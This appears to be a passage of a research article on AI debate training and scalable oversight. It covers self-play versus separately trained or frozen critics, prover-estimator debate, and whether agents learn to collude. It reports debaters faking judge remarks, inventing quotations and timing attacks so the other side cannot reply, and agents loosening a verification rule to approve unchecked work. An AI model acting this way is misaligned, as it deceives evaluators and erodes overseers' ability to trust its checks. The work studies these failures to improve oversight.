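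In self-play, Alice and Bob share one set of weights, and both rewards update it. If the model learns a new way to hide a mistake when playing Alice, it may also get better at spotting that trick when playing Bob. This keeps the two sides roughly equal in skill, though one role can still be easier to learn than the other.

When two lineages train together, Alice's rewards update only her weights and Bob's update only his. When Alice finds a new trick, Bob has to learn to counter it by losing to it. This may make him a more independent opponent, but nothing ensures that the two improve at the same speed. The developer would have to watch the win rates and intervene if one model pulled ahead, for example by pausing the leader's training or matching the weaker model against an earlier version of the stronger one.

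If Bob is a frozen outsider, perhaps a model that another company runs on its own servers, only Alice's weights change. He may match Alice at the start, but he can't adapt as she improves, so she can learn which errors he misses and keep making them. For Alice, a frozen Bob and a frozen judge together act as one fixed grader, which is better informed than the judge alone but still can't adapt.

| | Whose weights change | What keeps the sides matched | Likely failure |
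|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One shared set | Both roles use the same weights | One role is easier to win, or both share a blind spot |
| Two lineages trained together | Both models' | Only the developer's adjustments | One model dominates, or both settle into conventions |
| Frozen outsider | Alice's | Only the choice of outsider at the start | Alice learns tricks that work on this opponent |

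If one side dominates, training can stall. Many algorithms have a debater try the same turn several times, then reinforce the attempts that earn more than the average. If every attempt loses, none is above average and the debater learns nothing from that question. With eight independent attempts and a simple win-or-lose verdict, the Elo formula used earlier gives these figures:

| Bob's lead in Elo points | Alice's chance of winning an attempt | Questions on which all eight attempts have the same result |
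|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 200 | 24% | 11% |
| 400 | 9% | 47% |
| 800 | 1% | 92% |

The last column also applies to Bob's attempts, so a debater that wins almost every time stops learning too. A judge who gives partial scores would reduce this effect. The two lineages don't need to be exactly equal in strength, since a 200-point gap wastes only about one question in nine, but the developer has to stop the gap from growing.

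### What debate training has shown

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training language models to debate significantly improved the judge's accuracy, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. They used self-play, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier arguing both sides of debates about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% by the end of training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the model was rewarded only for persuading the judge.

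Part of this gain probably came from better evidence, because the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the stories than before training. Rebuttal seems to have mattered little, as the comparison with double consultancy also suggested. Debates worked as well when each side gave a single simultaneous speech, and so couldn't respond to the other, as when each gave two. If rebuttals from a copy added so little, an opponent with different rebuttals might not add much either. But small models may be bad at rebuttal, in which case the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

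The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on mathematics problems, again with shared weights. The researchers compared debate before a weaker judge with training on that judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
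| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that, after peaking, accuracy held steady with debate but fell with the judge alone. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't decline afterwards is much safer to use.

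The judge also stayed reliable for longer with a critic. Without one, its verdicts became steadily less informative about whether Alice was right, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice also learned to insert remarks that posed as the judge's or Bob's, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. She did not learn to do this when trained with a critic.

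However, debate needed restrictions to work. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. The roles had been unequal even though the debaters shared weights, so two lineages trained together would face this imbalance as well as any difference in skill.

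Bob's methods became more dishonest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, her accuracy nearly returned to its level with the normal judge, although her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

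A more knowledgeable critic might not have solved this. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob directly for classifying Alice's answers correctly, and he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Part of the difficulty was therefore convincing the judge, and a critic from another lineage would face the same judge.

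Wells and colleagues also used self-play, with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic and Llama 3.1 8B as a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with more turns, it began by agreeing with the solution and then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The published curves come from one run per setting.

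Both trends can occur at once because training compares each attempt with the others. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Most solutions lose, but correct ones still earn more than average, so training reinforces them. This would stop if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything.

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They expect similar behaviour from other models, and a critic from another lineage would have the same incentives. They suggest simultaneous closing statements and a large penalty for critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious. To keep the game zero-sum, the proposer would have to receive whatever the critic loses.

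### Does the critic need to learn too?

Freezing the critic is the easiest way to use another company's model, but the evidence on frozen critics conflicts. Kenton and colleagues tried them in preliminary runs and did no better than with the judge alone. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides.

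The two experiments applied different amounts of optimisation pressure. Gould and colleagues, whose debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, used best-of-N selection, which keeps the best-scoring of several attempts and doesn't change the model's weights. This can only find behaviour the model already shows occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can build up a trick over many small steps. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough for light optimisation but fail in a long training run. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics may also just have been poor critics for the task.

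### Do the theoretical guarantees survive unequal debaters?

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Their argument depends on training ending near a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy, including those it has never tried. A proof could show that models with realistic computing power can reach such an equilibrium, and rewards that level off would suggest that training has settled. But training can also settle because a debater has avoided trying a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out, and call it a major gap.

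A stable win rate doesn't prove that training has settled, because both sides may still be changing in step. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. The same test would work for models from two lineages.

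In the safety case, the model in training plays both sides. If Bob instead came from a weaker lineage, training could settle because he couldn't find Alice's flaws, and her rewards would look the same as if she had none. Buhl and colleagues propose several checks, including one that could expose this, in which the developer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob. If her reward then drops substantially, she had been benefiting from his failure to find better objections. A model from another lineage could play Bob in this check even if Alice had trained only against copies of herself.

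The safety case relies on the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is not. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factor, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false without knowing which. In an ordinary recursive debate, he has to choose one claim to challenge, and he will probably choose a true one.

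In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each claim a probability of being true, here 90%. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, gaining if she is right and losing if she is wrong. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She can't locate the factor either, so she can't exploit the hidden flaw.

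Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side:

- An honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, provided that she can settle every claim in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims don't overturn the conclusion.
- Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her rewards low on average while using only moderately more computation than she does.

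The stability condition excludes some correct arguments. If 50 steps must all hold and Bob gives each an independent 98% chance, the conclusion has only a 36% chance of being true. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version corrects this.

The guarantee for an honest Alice holds against any Bob, so it still applies when the debaters have different abilities. The protection against a dishonest Alice depends on Bob's abilities. The proof builds Bob from repeated queries to models of Alice's own class, so he can draw on anything she can do. A copy of Alice with extra computing time meets this condition, but a model from another lineage meets it only if it matches her abilities, because she could exploit any fact or skill it lacks. The theory therefore favours giving Bob's role to the stronger model. However, it assumes that human judgement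 is correct at the final step, so it doesn't cover a strong Bob who misleads the judge.

Training against a frozen outsider fits the theory worst. The result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. If Bob is the frozen outsider, the order is reversed, because his strategy is fixed and Alice learns the best reply to it.

Practical tests of this protocol have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They report misaligned incentives, although they designed the rewards to match the theory.

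### Can collusion be learned without shared weights?

Under the zero-sum argument, a debater should lose by staying silent about a flaw. But in settings with other rewards, agents can learn from feedback to be lenient with each other, without any change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that each complete a task and then check the other's work, over ten episodes. The rule is to accept the other's work only after receiving its complete log. The logs exceed the message limit, so the rule requires both agents to reject.

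After each verdict, the agent learns whether the other's work was correct, which it was about 87% of the time. An agent that follows the rule therefore repeatedly learns that it rejected correct work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unseen earns an average of 10*p* points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). At 87%, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Agents wrote notes to themselves that loosened the rule, then acted on them. In the first episode no agent accepted work without the log, but over all ten episodes both agents did so 65% of the time.

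This calculation doesn't depend on the other agent's lineage. An agent would get the same feedback about a partner from another developer, as long as that partner was usually right. The experiments don't confirm this directly, because both agents started from the same Qwen model.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depended on whether the log had arrived, and the rate of joint acceptance without the log fell to 1%. When they paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts, and its untrained partner did so 69% of the time. The rate for an untrained agent in an untrained pair was 72.5%. Each agent kept its habit when its partner changed, although the partner was only an earlier version of the same model.

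Unlike in judged debate, both agents in this game receive the same reward, so both gain when they approve each other's correct work. In a zero-sum debate, Bob gains when Alice loses, which pushes him to oppose her. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded. In both experiments the reward overrode the written rule, so the agents agreed too much in the shared-reward game and Bob objected too much in the debate.

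### Would rotating opponents help?

Rotating opponents would probably not prevent the collusion that Luo and colleagues observed. An agent that remembers being marked wrong for rejecting would apply that lesson to its next partner, which is also usually right. Limiting the agents' memory reduces this kind of collusion, but Luo and colleagues object that memory also makes agents useful over long tasks.

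Rotation is more promising against a convention that depends on a particular partner. Suppose Alice and Bob have trained together and never question each other's definitions. The habit harms neither of them until Alice meets an opponent who does question definitions, and she has no defence prepared. If she meets such opponents during training, she starts to lose debates because of the habit, and training can remove it.

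The silence game from earlier shows roughly how large this effect is. If Alice expects Bob to stay silent with probability 0.95, she joins him whenever mutual silence is worth more than about 1.05 wins. If half of her opponents are outsiders who always speak up, the probability of silence falls to 0.475 and the threshold doubles to about 2.1 wins. Mixing in outsiders works only if Alice can't tell which opponent she is facing. If she recognises Bob's style, she can stay silent with him and speak up against everyone else, so the developer might need to rewrite the opponents' statements in a uniform style.

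Alice could also learn the weaknesses of every opponent in the rotation. If she trains against five frozen outsiders, her safest errors are the ones all five miss, and there will be more of these as strong models become more alike.

A developer could detect some partner-specific tricks by keeping one lineage out of training and using it only for tests. If Alice's win rate rises against her training partners but falls against the reserved model, she has probably learned habits that work only on those partners. Arnesen and colleagues ran a similar check with a new judge. Win rates under the original and new judges had a correlation of 0.98 for trained debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned tactics specific to the original judge, while the debaters' tactics carried over to the new one.

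### Access, cost and contracts

To train two lineages together, a developer needs a way to update both models, and usually lacks one when the second model belongs to a competitor. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. Arnesen and colleagues used such a service at OpenAI to train their GPT-4-Turbo judge on examples of human judgements. Joint debate training needs more than this, because the second model has to generate statements, receive rewards and update its weights repeatedly as its opponent changes. Without that access, a developer can use either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or another company's closed model, which stays fixed during training.

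The computing cost can be modest with open models. Wells and colleagues estimate that each training step of 512 debates cost about $2.50, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Comparing four set-ups with three runs each would cost about $3,000, and larger models could raise that tenfold. Two open models of the same size, each playing one fixed role, would process about as many tokens as one model playing both. They would need twice the memory, as Kenton and colleagues note, but would avoid the risk that learning one role interferes with learning the other.

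A frozen model from another lineage needs no training, but a commercial provider may charge far more per token. In a run the size of the one Wells and colleagues describe, a critic that speaks twice per debate would write more than 100,000 statements. Each request would also send the provider a question and an answer from a model that may be unreleased. If the questions come from private research or customer data, the developer may not be free to share them.

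Contracts can be an obstacle even when a developer has the technical access. Companies that sell access to closed models have commonly prohibited customers from using the outputs to develop competing models. Bob's objections would help determine Alice's reward and therefore her weights, even though she would not be copying his text. Whether that breaches a contract depends on the exact wording, so a developer would need to check the current terms and probably get written permission. Open-weight models can run on the developer's own computers, which solves the confidentiality problem, but their licences may also carry restrictions.
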